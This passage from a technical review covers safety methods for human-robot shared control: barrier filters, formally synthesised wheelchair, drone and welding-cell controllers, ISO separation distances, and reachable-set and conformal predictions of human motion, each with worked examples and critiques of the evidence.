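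Oh and colleagues conclude that the smooth filter does not compromise the driver's sense of control, but the evidence for this is weaker. Unassisted drivers gave the highest average ratings for control. The difference from the smooth filter was not significant, but the groups had only 25 to 29 people, so a modest loss is still possible. Neither filter significantly reduced collisions with the other car. The researchers had not trained the filters against a hostile opponent, because a filter trained to avoid deliberate ramming would never let the driver overtake. They also warn that drivers may come to rely on the filter and learn less. The study did not separately examine moments when the driver was right and the filter wrong, so it provides little evidence about whether operators lose authority when they need it.

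Less work for the operator is not evidence of more safety. In *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025), people steered a legged robot with a barrier-based controller whose share of the command fell from 0.3 to 0.1 whenever they moved the joystick. They had to intervene less than under manual control, but the study found no statistically significant improvement in safety. Xu and colleagues found that users of their wheelchair gave about a quarter as much joystick input in shared mode as in manual mode. The amount of input alone is not enough to tell whether users made less effort or had less influence over the wheelchair.

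Zhang and Tron's filter calculates a safe command, but the robot still carries out the operator's own command, and the operator feels the difference as a force on the control handle. To personalise the force, the operator watches a replay of an earlier session and marks how strong it should have been at a few moments. Software then adjusts the parameters k₁ and k₂ to match, so the same operator can have a strong force near pedestrians and a weak one near walls. The barrier function no longer guarantees that the robot avoids collisions, because the operator can push through the force.

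## Generating a controller from a safety specification

The filters in the previous section follow rules that an engineer wrote. In synthesis, software generates the controller from a requirement and a model of the robot, its surroundings and its operator. The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes a clear trend toward synthesis, and tools for verifying finished designs now often produce the controller as well.

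The guarantee for a generated controller, like a design-time proof, covers only what the model describes. In shared control, the description of the operator is usually the most doubtful part of the model.

### States, actions and probabilities

In *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues consider a powered wheelchair that must cross a room to reach the exit while a robotic vacuum cleaner moves around. The user may misjudge where the vacuum cleaner is going, and the interface may misread the user's commands.

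They model the scene as a Markov decision process, which has three main parts:

- **States.** Each state combines a position of the chair on a grid with a position of the vacuum cleaner.
- **Actions.** In every state the chair can go left, right, up or down.
- **Transition probabilities.** For each state and action, the model gives the probability of every possible next state. The chair moves as intended with probability 0.7 and drifts into each of two neighbouring cells with probability 0.15.

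"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the chair got there. A strategy gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a user in one cell might steer up 80% of the time and right 20% of the time. Once the strategy is fixed, software can calculate the probability of any outcome.

The requirement is a formula in probabilistic temporal logic:

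P≥0.7 (¬crash U target)

The U stands for "until", so the chair must have at least a 0.7 probability of reaching the target without crashing on the way. The formula combines safety and liveness. A threshold of 0.7 is far too low for a real wheelchair but enough to demonstrate the method.

Longer tasks need some memory. When a drone must patrol three regions in order, its next destination depends on which region it visited last, so the software adds that information to the state.

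### Estimating the operator's strategy

No user could write down a probability for every action in thousands of states. Cubuktepe and colleagues therefore had people steer a simulated wheelchair and estimated each person's strategy by inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour.

The researchers choose a few features that might matter to the driver, such as the distances to the obstacle and the exit. The software then adjusts the weight of each feature until a simulated driver with those weights behaves like the real one on average. Many strategies can fit the same recordings, and the maximum-entropy version of the method picks the most random of them to avoid adding preferences that the recordings do not support.

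The estimated strategy covers every state, including those the participant never visited, but the habits it captures depend on the features. If a user keeps away from the left wall because of poor sight on that side, and no feature describes the wall, the strategy will not include that habit. Other researchers start from a cognitive model of how operators decide, rather than fitting a strategy to recorded commands.

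### A small blending example

Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016), in *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, an earlier version of the work, give an abstract example with two decisions. It could describe a short wheelchair journey:

| Decision | Option | Probability that it goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a route | Direct | 0.6 (the chair enters the vacuum cleaner's path) |
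| | Detour | 0.4 (the same) |
| Once in its path | Carry on | 0.6 (the chair crashes) |
| | Wait | 0.4 (the same) |

The probability of a crash must not exceed 0.21. A user who picks each option half the time enters the vacuum cleaner's path with probability 0.5 and then crashes with probability 0.5. The overall probability of a crash is therefore 0.25, which exceeds the limit.

Let x be the probability of choosing the riskier option at each decision. The probability of a crash is then

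(0.4 + 0.2x)²

This stays within 0.21 as long as x is at most 0.29. The smallest sufficient correction therefore lowers x from 0.5 to 0.29 at both decisions, a change of 0.21.

The automation has to supply that correction through blending. If b is the operator's share, the blended strategy is

σ_blend = b · σ_operator + (1 − b) · σ_automation

With b = 0.5, the automation must choose the riskier option with probability 0.08, because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.29. With b = 0.6, the user alone contributes 0.30, so no automation strategy can meet the requirement. The highest workable share for this user is 0.58.

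This kind of blending mixes probabilities instead of averaging directions. With b = 0.5, the chair randomly carries out the user's command half the time and the automation's the other half. In the barrier example from the first section, the robot would steer left or right at each step, never halfway between. It could still switch sides from one step to the next, but the calculation accounts for that because it covers the whole journey.

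### Finding the smallest change

For the full wheelchair model, the software has to solve this problem:

minimise δ = max |σ_blend(s, a) − σ_operator(s, a)| over all states s and actions a

subject to P(¬crash U target) ≥ 0.7 under σ_blend

The problem is hard to solve because probabilities at successive decisions multiply, as in the squared expression above, and crossing a room takes many decisions. Jansen and colleagues found that solving it directly was feasible only for very small models.

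The 2019 method changes the variables. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the chair takes action a in state s, and x(s) the total over all actions in that state. The strategy is then the ratio x(s, a)/x(s). The chair must leave each state as often as it enters, which gives a simple equation for every state, and the probability of success is the total flow into the target. The limit on the change becomes

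|x(s, a) − σ_operator(s, a) · x(s)| ≤ δ · x(s)

The right-hand side multiplies δ by another unknown. Fixing δ makes every condition linear, so standard software can quickly determine whether a solution exists. The method therefore tries fixed values of δ, choosing them by bisection, which halves the range of possible values each time.

In the small example, the range starts at 0 to 1:

| Value of δ tried | Lowest possible crash probability | Within 0.21? |
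|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.160 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.203 | Yes |
| 0.125 | 0.226 | No |
| 0.1875 | 0.214 | No |
| 0.21875 | 0.208 | Yes |

After five attempts the answer lies between 0.1875 and 0.21875, and ten attempts would narrow the range to about 0.001.

### Results for wheelchairs and drones

Five people took part in the wheelchair experiment and three in the drone experiment, all in simulation. For one wheelchair participant on an 8 × 8 grid, the estimated strategy reached the exit safely with probability 0.546. The new method met the 0.7 threshold by changing no action's probability by more than 0.03. The earlier method, which repaired the strategy step by step without looking for the smallest change, needed 0.15. On larger grids the difference grew:

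| Grid | States | Largest change, earlier method | Largest change, bisection | Time, bisection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 2,304 | 0.145 | 0.031 | 31 s |
| 10 × 10 | 3,600 | 0.231 | 0.042 | 45 s |
| 12 × 12 | 14,400 | 0.339 | 0.050 | 7.5 min |
| 20 × 20 | 40,000 | 0.373 | 0.048 | 28 min |

The drone had to patrol three regions while avoiding two enemy aircraft and two restricted zones, in a model with 15,625 states. At a threshold of 0.7, bisection changed the operator's strategy by at most 0.038, compared with 0.418 for the earlier method. At 0.9, the earlier method found no solution within an hour, while bisection took 13 minutes and needed a change of 0.093. Cubuktepe and colleagues also limited the average time to reach the next region. Tightening that limit from 80 steps to 20 raised the required change at the 0.9 threshold from 0.100 to 0.598, which means the automation largely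 replaced the operator's strategy in some states.

A small change in strategy does not mean that the operator keeps control. In the two-decision example, Jansen and colleagues also set the operator's share to 0.1 and to 0. The blended strategy and the change of 0.21 stayed the same, even though the chair ignores the operator's commands when the share is 0. The automation then imitates the operator's habits but makes fewer risky choices. The measure compares how often the chair takes each action over many journeys, but an operator who wants to turn left now cares whether the chair obeys that command.

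Jansen and colleagues also had one participant drive again with assistance. They report that the automation mostly corrected deliberately bad decisions. This participant's calculated probability of success rose from 0.546 to 0.747, and in simulated runs of the blended strategy the chair avoided a crash about 70% of the time. Those runs used the estimated strategy in place of the person, so they support the calculation but don't show whether the estimate matches how the person drives.

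### Why the estimate needs 1,060 demonstrations

Cubuktepe and colleagues calculate that 1,060 demonstrations are enough to estimate an operator's probability of success to within 0.05, with 99% confidence. The number follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to be from its true value.

Suppose a user drives n times under the same conditions. Each drive counts as 1 if the chair arrives safely and 0 if it does not. Let p be the true probability of success and p̂ the observed share of successes. Hoeffding's inequality states that

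P(|p̂ − p| ≥ γ) ≤ 2 · e^(−2nγ²)

For 99% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.01:

2 · e^(−2nγ²) ≤ 0.01

2nγ² ≥ ln 200 ≈ 5.298

n ≥ 5.298 ÷ (2 × 0.05²) = 1,059.7

This rounds up to 1,060. For an error of 0.1, the same formula gives 265, the figure in the 2016 paper. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of drives.

The derivation works if each sample is a complete, independent drive, but Cubuktepe and colleagues define a sample as a single command and then call the 1,060 samples demonstrations. Successive commands in one drive depend on each other, and one command rarely determines whether a drive succeeds. If a drive takes a minute, 1,060 drives take nearly 18 hours, and the user will probably improve or tire in that time, which changes the conditions. If the samples are instead single commands, there are fewer than one for every two states, even on the smallest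 grid.

The inequality also concerns only how often the user succeeds when driving alone. Two users who each succeed 55% of the time would need different help if one crashed mostly near the exit and the other in the middle of the room. Whether the estimated strategy puts the risk in the right places depends on the features the researchers chose, and collecting more drives cannot correct a poor choice of features.

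### When the operator changes

The guarantee applies to the blend of the automation's strategy with one particular operator strategy. Suppose the user in the two-decision example has a share of 0.5, and the automation chooses the riskier option with probability 0.08. The user then grows impatient and always takes the direct route and carries on. The blended probability of the riskier option rises from 0.29 to 0.54, and the probability of a crash becomes

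(0.4 + 0.2 × 0.54)² ≈ 0.26

That exceeds the limit of 0.21, although neither the software nor the room has changed. The guarantee no longer applies, but the assistance still helps, because this user would crash with probability 0.36 without it.

Assistance may cause such a change, for example if the user stops looking out for the vacuum cleaner. Cubuktepe and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the user intends every command to meet the requirement and does not adapt to the help. When they changed the probabilities in the drone operator's estimated strategy by up to 0.5 and ran the synthesis again, the repaired strategy at the 0.7 threshold changed by up to 0.51. A controller designed for the old behaviour may therefore suit the new behaviour poorly. *Flip Co-op* (2025) similarly notes that blending in general relies heavily on accurate predictions of the operator's intent.

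A designer could instead demand that the requirement hold whatever the user does. In the example, the automation would always choose the safer option, and the user's share could be at most 0.29, the largest permitted probability of the riskier option. Relying on the estimated strategy doubles the maximum share to 0.58, but the extra control is safe only while the user keeps behaving as estimated.

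Another option is a shield, as in the previous section. When no crash is acceptable, the shield can permit every action from which the robot can still stay safe. With a probability threshold, whether an action is acceptable can depend on which other actions the shield permits. Suppose the limit in the example were 0.25. Taking the direct route and then waiting gives a crash probability of 0.24, as does taking the detour and then carrying on, but taking the direct route and then carrying on gives 0.36. A shield that considers only the current state can therefore permit the direct route or carrying on, but not both, and neither choice is more permissive than the other. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that no shield for probabilistic safety can keep both of the strong guarantees of classical shields, on safety and on permissiveness.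 The paper constructs shields that keep the safety guarantee.

### A safety controller for a welding cell

*Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) applies synthesis to a welding cell at a British company. An operator and a robot arm exchange workpieces at a workbench, and the arm carries each piece to a spot welder. The two mostly share space rather than control, although the options include hand-guided welding, in which control is shared. The synthesised software switches the cell to a safer mode when the operator comes too close and returns it to work afterwards.

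The engineers start with a list of hazards, such as the operator and the robot using the workbench at the same time, or the operator standing near the active welder. Each hazard becomes a "risk factor" whose state is inactive, active, mitigated or accident. The engineers also list possible responses to each one. If the operator is close to the welder, for example, the controller could cut the power, hold the robot in a monitored stop or switch to hand guiding. Each response has scores for disruption, nuisance and effort.

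The model also includes errors by people and sensors. In *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020) assume a 10% chance that the operator enters the cell while knowing that the robot and welder are active. They also assume that the range finder misses 5% of entries and that an undetected or unhandled hazard leads to an accident 20% of the time. Multiplying these figures gives one accident from an undetected entry per 1,000 opportunities for the operator to enter. The later study uses the same figures and describes its probabilities as best guesses, because accident data were generally not available.

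A tool called Yap turns the risk model and the possible responses into a Markov decision process. PRISM, the probabilistic model checker from the section on design-time proof, can calculate the probability of an accident under each candidate controller and select the best one. In the improved version, a program called evoChecker uses an evolutionary search to explore the candidates and compares them using PRISM's calculations.

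The software checks that the controller responds to each hazard and lets the process finish afterwards. It also checks the model, for instance by confirming that hazards can occur but are not inevitable. If nobody in the model could ever enter the cell, every controller would appear safe. evoChecker relaxes the constraints when no candidate meets them all, so engineers have to confirm that the chosen controller still satisfies the original limits.

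### Choosing between safety and productivity

The search usually produces several controllers, each of which is better than the others in some respect. Gleirscher and colleagues compare controllers by productivity and risk, both in units they defined for the model:

| Operator at the workbench | Operator inside the cell | Productivity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | 37.06 | 0 |
| Limit force | Stop | 44.75 | 9 |
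| Stop | Limit force | 46.26 | 49 |
| Stop | Adapt speed to distance | 48.15 | 59 |
| Limit force | Limit force | 49.90 | 58 |
| Limit force | Adapt speed to distance | 51.42 | 68 |
| No safety controller | No safety controller | 64.19 | 291 |

The most productive controller achieves 39% more than the one that always stops, and carries 77% less risk than having no controller. It is about 20% less productive than the uncontrolled cell. (The paper gives 25%, which is how much more productive the uncontrolled cell is.)

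The second row looks like the best trade-off between productivity and risk. Limiting force at the workbench instead of stopping raises productivity by 21% and adds only 9 units of risk. Moving to the third row gains another 3% but makes the risk more than five times as high. The fourth row is never the right choice on these two measures, because the fifth is both more productive and less risky. A company could see this from the table even if it trusted only the order of the numbers and not their exact values.

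In the improved version of the model, Gleirscher and colleagues calculated the probability that the process returns from a hazardous state to a safe one without an accident. The average rose from 87% without a controller to 97% with one, so the probability of an accident fell from 13% to 3%. These figures assume that a hazard has already arisen, so they are not accident rates per shift. The average also gives rare hazards the same weight as common ones. In the worst state, the probability of a safe return was 63% with or without the controller.

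Gleirscher and colleagues argue that their conclusions depend more on which activities are riskier than on accurate probabilities. That argument is reasonable for choosing between controllers, but it does not justify using the 97% figure as a prediction for a real factory. If the range finder missed 10% of entries instead of 5%, accidents from undetected entries would double.

### From the model to a digital twin

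The chosen controller starts as a list of states and transitions, which Yap translates into C# code. The code recognises combinations of events and sends commands such as "switch to force limiting" or "tell the operator to leave". The team ran this code on a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the cell that can exchange data with the real equipment. The longest control cycle took about 40 milliseconds, during which a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 6 centimetres.

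In 100 tests, a simulated operator reached across the workbench and then walked to the welder, pausing for random lengths of time. The tests covered every planned combination of human interference with robot and welder activity. The controller passed all the tests, which took less than two hours in total.

The team then added a second operator. While one person reached across the workbench, the other walked up to the welder. The controller handled the hazard at the workbench but did not react to the person in the cell. The welder stayed active, and that person received no warning. The model assumed a single operator, who cannot be in both places at once, so it excluded this combination of hazards. The assumption made the model smaller, but the software also built it into the controller.

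Gleirscher and colleagues explain that the case of two operators was not relevant to this process and that a wider risk assessment would normally catch it. But it is not unusual for a supervisor in a factory to step in and help. The pandemic kept the team from testing the controller in the physical cell, so their results do not cover real sensors or people. The same project contributed to guidance on safety assurance.

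### What each method assumes and what remains to test

| | Wheelchair and drones | Welding cell |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the human model | Recorded commands from each participant | Engineers' estimates of typical errors |
| Main assumption about people | The user keeps the same strategy | One operator, with fixed error probabilities |
| Largest model reported | 40,000 states | About 22,000 states |
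| Tests of the result | Simulation, and one participant driving again | 100 runs on a digital twin |

The wheelchair model is specific to its user but does not account for changes in that user. The welding model requires no recordings from individual workers, but it does not distinguish careful workers from hurried ones. An earlier version of the welding model had another problem, because the optimisation chose the operator's actions as well as the controller's. With all seven risk factors included, the average freedom from accidents was 72% when the software maximised productivity and 100% when it concentrated on the controller's actions. The improved version replaces the operator's choices with random ones, and Gleirscher and colleagues suggest game theory as the next step.

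*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) takes that approach for systems that combine people, software and machines. Its controller can leave the human alone, give advice or intervene. The model checker UPPAAL treats the situation as a game and looks for a strategy that meets the requirements against every human behaviour the model permits, including the least helpful. Researchers therefore don't need exact probabilities, but they still have to learn from data which behaviours to permit. If the model leaves out a behaviour, as the welding model left out the second operator, the strategy may not handle it.

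All these models are coarse. In a room 8 metres across, a 20 × 20 grid has cells 40 centimetres wide, so it cannot distinguish a gap of 5 centimetres from one of 35. The welding model reduces the operator's position to a few places, such as "in the cell" and "at the welding spot". Engineers therefore still need to test whether the sensors identify the right state and whether the machine reacts in time. For the wheelchair, they would also need to record users again after weeks of driving with assistance and recalculate the probability of a crash with the new strategy. For the welding cell, they could start by counting how often people enter while the welder is active, and how many enter at once.

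## Predicting where a person's body can move

The wheelchair and welding models in the previous section rely on estimates of what people usually do. A simpler human model leaves out habits and intentions and assumes only a limit on how fast a body can move. The robot must then remain safe for every movement within that limit.

### The protective separation distance

The protective separation distance is the gap that a robot under speed and separation monitoring needs in order to stop before anyone can reach it. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

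S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new edition of ISO 10218 moved this calculation into Annex L of Part 2. ISO classes that annex as normative, so anyone who uses this method to meet the standard must follow it.

Suppose a robot approaches a person at 1.0 metre per second. It takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 to stop, and it travels 15 centimetres while braking.

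| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.15 m |
| C, Z_d, Z_r | Allowances for how far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it, and for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.20 m in total |

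The sum is 1.09 metres, and the person's assumed movement accounts for more than half of it.

If the sensors do not measure the person's speed, the calculation uses 1.6 metres per second at separations above half a metre and 2.0 below, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) traces these speeds to ISO 13855, which uses 1.6 for a walking body and 2.0 for a reaching hand or arm. The paper also gives the intrusion allowance for a light curtain as 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size of object the curtain can detect, in millimetres. A curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres wide needs an allowance of 128 millimetres.

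The speed assumed for a person greatly affects the distance the robot must keep. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses 0.8 metres per second because its workspace is small, which gives a distance of about 0.35 metres. At 1.6 metres per second, the same robot would need 0.53 metres.

The other values can change in service. In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a robot needs 1.90 metres of separation under normal conditions, but 2.86 metres with slower reactions, weaker braking and less accurate sensing. A person standing 2 metres away is then 86 centimetres too close, although neither the person's behaviour nor the robot's program has changed.

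An operator who guides a robot arm by hand is already touching it, so no separation distance can protect that hand. Keeping the distance given by the formula can still protect bystanders, or people working near a robot that someone steers remotely.

### Reachable sets of the body

A reachable set contains every position that each part of a person's body could occupy within a given time. It is more detailed than a single distance, which is calculated as if the whole person were one object moving straight at the robot.

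To calculate it, software encloses each body part in a simple shape, such as a sphere or a capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends). It then enlarges the shape's radius over time:

r(t) = r₀ + v_max · t

Suppose a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres encloses a hand that can move at up to 2.0 metres per second. To be sure of still enclosing the hand, the sphere must grow to a radius of 30 centimetres after 0.1 seconds and 90 centimetres after 0.4 seconds.

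A limit on acceleration makes the set smaller. If the hand starts at rest and cannot accelerate faster than 20 metres per second squared, the radius grows by 10 centimetres instead of 20 in the first 0.1 seconds. After 0.4 seconds the radius has grown by 70 centimetres instead of 80, which is still a difference of only 10 centimetres, so acceleration limits help most when the robot can stop quickly.

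Software generally cannot compute the exact set of positions a person could reach, so it computes a larger set that contains it (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024, *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*). The robot may therefore stop unnecessarily, but the larger set includes every position the person could reach, provided that the person's speed and the sensors' errors and delays stay within the assumed limits.

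### One cycle of online verification

Pereira, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, use reachable sets to check a robot arm's movements while it works. As with the shields described earlier, the robot takes a step only if it can still stop safely afterwards. Their controller runs through this cycle every 2 milliseconds:

1. The robot carries out a short step that the software has already checked, along with a braking manoeuvre that could follow it.
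2. Meanwhile, the software plans the next step and a braking manoeuvre from the end of that step. Braking changes the arm's speed but keeps it on its planned path.
3. The software calculates the space the arm could sweep through before it stops and the space the person could reach in that time. It adds 12 milliseconds to the person's time to cover delays in the cameras, the network and the software.
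4. If the two spaces do not overlap, the robot adopts the new plan. If they do, the robot carries out the braking manoeuvre that the software checked in the previous cycle.
5. While the robot brakes, the software plans a return to full speed and checks that plan in the same way.

Because the robot starts at rest, it always has a checked stop available. The guarantee is that the arm will be stationary before anyone touches it, although a person can still walk into it.

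This version requires the arm's path in advance, which is a problem in shared control because the operator can change direction at any moment. Thumm and colleagues' SARA shield does not have this requirement. It turns each new command into one short step and a braking manoeuvre, then checks both. They designed it for autonomous robots, but the same check could be applied to a blended command.

### A comparison with static safety zones

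Pereira and colleagues tested their method with 28 people aged 22 to 30 who had little or no experience of robots. Each participant assembled a children's jigsaw puzzle at a table and fetched the pieces one at a time from the base of a moving robot arm. They did this 12 times over three separate days.

The arm used online verification with 15 participants and, with the other 13, stopped whenever they entered a fixed box around its workspace. The box included a 37-centimetre margin, the distance a person moving at 2.0 metres per second covers in the 0.186 seconds the system needed to detect them and stop. Both groups wore the same motion-capture markers, so differences in sensing cannot explain the results.

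| Median over all trials | Online verification | Static zone |
|---|---|---|
| Time the robot lost to slowing and stopping | 36.2 s | 56.6 s |
| Time the person took | 137.4 s | 128.5 s |

The robot lost 36% less time with online verification, but the difference in the participants' own times was not statistically significant. One participant reported watching which way the arm was moving and taking pieces from the other side. This helps with online verification but not with a static zone, which stops the arm wherever the person reaches.

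Questionnaires showed no significant difference in perceived safety between the two groups after the first trial. After 12 trials, both groups felt safer than at the start, but the static-zone group felt significantly safer than the online-verification group. Pereira and colleagues suggest this is because the arm stopped earlier and further away. Six of the 15 people in the online-verification group said they needed more time to adapt to the robot, compared with one of the 13 in the static-zone group.

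The study provides good evidence about efficiency and perception for a small arm that moved at no more than 0.43 metres per second. Its safety claim depends on the proof, and therefore on the 2.0 metres per second limit and the 12-millisecond delay. Factory cameras may be much slower, and a delay of 100 milliseconds would add about 18 centimetres to the radius of every body part.

### What worst-case assumptions cost

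A robot that must always allow for someone rushing at it will often move slowly or stand still. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give a version of the separation formula that calculates the highest permitted speed at each distance. With their settings (a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared and a minimum gap of 0.25 metres), the limits in metres per second are:

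| Distance | Person assumed to approach at 1.6 m/s | Person assumed to stand still |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 m | 0.56 | 1.60 |
| 2.0 m | 1.41 | 2.61 |

If the person is in fact standing still a metre away, the worst-case assumption costs the robot about two-thirds of its permitted speed.

Parma and colleagues used recorded human movement to compare controllers in simulations of just over four hours. A controller that assumed a fixed human speed ran the robot at an average of 15% of its normal pace and completed 41 rounds of its task. Another, which used the person's measured speed and acceleration, completed 994. But the second controller could also swerve off its path, which the first could not, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from better prediction.

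The prediction also assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant while the robot brakes. Suppose a hand is at rest 60 centimetres from an arm approaching at 1.0 metre per second. The arm needs 35 centimetres to stop, leaving the required 25-centimetre gap, so it can continue under this prediction. If the hand then darts toward the arm and reaches 2.0 metres per second within 0.2 seconds, the two collide after about 0.27 seconds, while the arm is still moving at 0.7 metres per second.

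Parma and colleagues argue that the 25-centimetre gap allows for such changes and that the controller updates its prediction 500 times a second. But in this example the hand travels about 35 centimetres before the collision, and frequent updates cannot shorten the arm's braking distance.

Engineers can also reduce stops without assuming that people move more slowly or predictably:

- **Shrinking the zone when the robot slows.** *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot that recalculates its separation distance every 0.1 seconds. Production took 11% longer than it would have without any safety interventions. The cost of worst-case assumptions probably depends largely on how often people come near.
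- **Changing the layout.** *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) deals with large zones that passers-by often enter, stopping the robot each time. It maps where people actually walk and uses the map to propose new zones.
- **Permitting gentle contact.** SARA shield lets the arm keep moving near a person if its energy on impact would be below the limit for that body part. It uses the reachable sets to check whether the arm could clamp the person, in which case a lower limit applies.

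### Predictions with a measured failure rate

Another approach is to predict the person's likely movement and measure how often the prediction is wrong. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that adds error margins to any predictor's output.

A neural network forecasts the positions of 13 body joints up to 0.4 seconds ahead, along with its uncertainty about each one. The researchers ran it on recordings they had not used for training and divided each error by the uncertainty the network had given. They then chose a factor α large enough to cover 99.99% of the results. In operation, the software surrounds each predicted joint position with a sphere of radius

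r = α · σ

where σ is the network's uncertainty. With α = 6 and σ = 2 centimetres, for example, the radius is 12 centimetres.

They compared two versions with the fixed-speed model on a public dataset of recorded human movement. One version had a separate factor for each joint and moment, and the other had a single, larger factor for the whole forecast.

| | Fixed speed (2.0 m/s) | Separate factors | Single factor |
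|---|---|---|---|
| Median volume | 0.69 m³ | 0.09 m³ | 0.41 m³ |
| Volume exceeded in 5% of cases | 3.2 m³ | 0.65 m³ | 6.4 m³ |
| Forecasts that missed at least one joint | 0.29% | 1.3% | 0.05% |
| Dangerous failures per hour, upper bound | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |

With separate factors, the median volume was 7.6 times smaller than with the fixed-speed model, but the forecasts missed a joint more than four times as often. The single factor gave both a smaller median volume and fewer misses than the fixed-speed model, but it reserved about twice as much space in the most uncertain cases, where it would stop the robot more often. A probabilistic prediction is therefore not always less cautious than a fixed-speed one.

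The calibration step is essential. When Thumm and colleagues used the network's own uncertainty estimates without it, 18% of forecasts missed at least one joint.

A missed joint causes harm only if the robot hits the person. To estimate how often that would happen, the researchers replayed the failed forecasts at 265 billion random positions around a simulated robot. With separate factors, they found four dangerous contacts. The resulting bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour just meets performance level d, which requires fewer than 10⁻⁶.

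That figure assumes the person is in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes per hour. If contacts rise in proportion to exposure, a person in its path for 23 minutes per hour would face about ten times the failure rate, far outside level d. In shared control, the operator may stay close to the robot for a whole shift.

The guarantee also requires new movements to resemble the recorded ones. The researchers calibrated the system on half of one person's recordings and tested it on one other person. They added a monitor to detect unfamiliar inputs, but in this test it removed only 2 of the 436 failed forecasts. They assume that exactly one person is present, much like the welding-cell model that failed when a second operator entered. They acknowledge that a low failure rate is not enough to qualify their system for level d, because it has no backup if its single processing channel fails.

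### Whether people stay within the speed limit

The worst-case guarantee fails if a body part moves faster than the assumed limit. Thumm and colleagues removed all test data in which this happened, so their results cannot show how often people exceed 2.0 metres per second. The fixed-speed model's remaining misses must come from errors in the estimated starting position.

An engineer could fill this gap by recording workers at the actual task, including hurried reaches and stumbles, and counting how often they exceed the limit. Pereira and colleagues had earlier derived limits on speed and acceleration from recordings of deliberately extreme movements, although their jigsaw study used only the speed limit of 2.0 metres per second. A speed limit is easier to check than a forecast because it does not depend on what a person intends or the order in which they act. This makes it the safer basis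 for deciding when to stop the arm if an operator works close to it all day.

### Combining forecasts with worst-case limits

Designers can use more than one kind of prediction. *Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior* (2019) calculates a series of nested sets, each with a probability. The smaller sets cover the most likely movements. The largest covers every movement in the model and can serve as the most cautious safety limit.

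*HumanHalo* (Schaefer, Oleynikova and colleagues, 2025) uses the two kinds of prediction for different purposes in a small drone that flies near people. A learned forecast helps the drone choose where to go, for example to stay in front of a walking person. Only the reachable sets determine which commands are allowed, so a poor forecast can make the drone less efficient but cannot loosen its safety limits.

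The drone also switches between two models of the body. For predictions up to 0.2 seconds ahead, it uses 14 shapes that follow the torso, limbs and head. Beyond that, these shapes may not contain every possible movement, so it uses a single cylinder wide enough for outstretched arms.

Schaefer and colleagues allow the drone's and the person's reachable sets to overlap, as long as the drone can still reach some position that the person cannot. This is less restrictive than Pereira and colleagues' rule, but the proof assumes that measurements are exact and that the software always finds a permitted command. If it finds none, for example after a sensing error, the drone relaxes the constraints and tries to move away from the person, and the guarantee no longer applies.

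Thumm and colleagues' camera system also switches methods when it detects an unfamiliar input, but it reuses its previous forecast. Reusing forecasts reduced the share of time without enough valid camera data by 24%, although the researchers had not calibrated the guarantee for reused forecasts. A more cautious design would switch to the fixed-speed model, starting from the last reliable position. After half a second, the space reserved for each body part would extend a metre further in every direction, and a nearby robot would usually have to stop.

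## Modelling how operators decide and make mistakes

A limit on how fast a body can move is enough to calculate when a robot arm must stop. It does not help an engineer predict whether an operator will skip a step, misread a display or rely on assistance that is switched off. Engineers use four kinds of model for those questions:

| Model | Inputs | Outputs | How it enters a formal analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
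| Task model with inserted errors | The correct procedure and a maximum number of errors | Every sequence of actions within that maximum | A model checker explores the sequences together with a model of the machine |
| Cognitive architecture | What the person perceives, knows and is trying to do | Timed decisions and actions | Engineers reduce it to a model with a limited number of states |
| Choice model | A value for each available action | A probability for each action | The probabilities go into a Markov model |
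| Human reliability analysis | Ratings of the working conditions | A probability for each type of error | The probabilities go into a task model |

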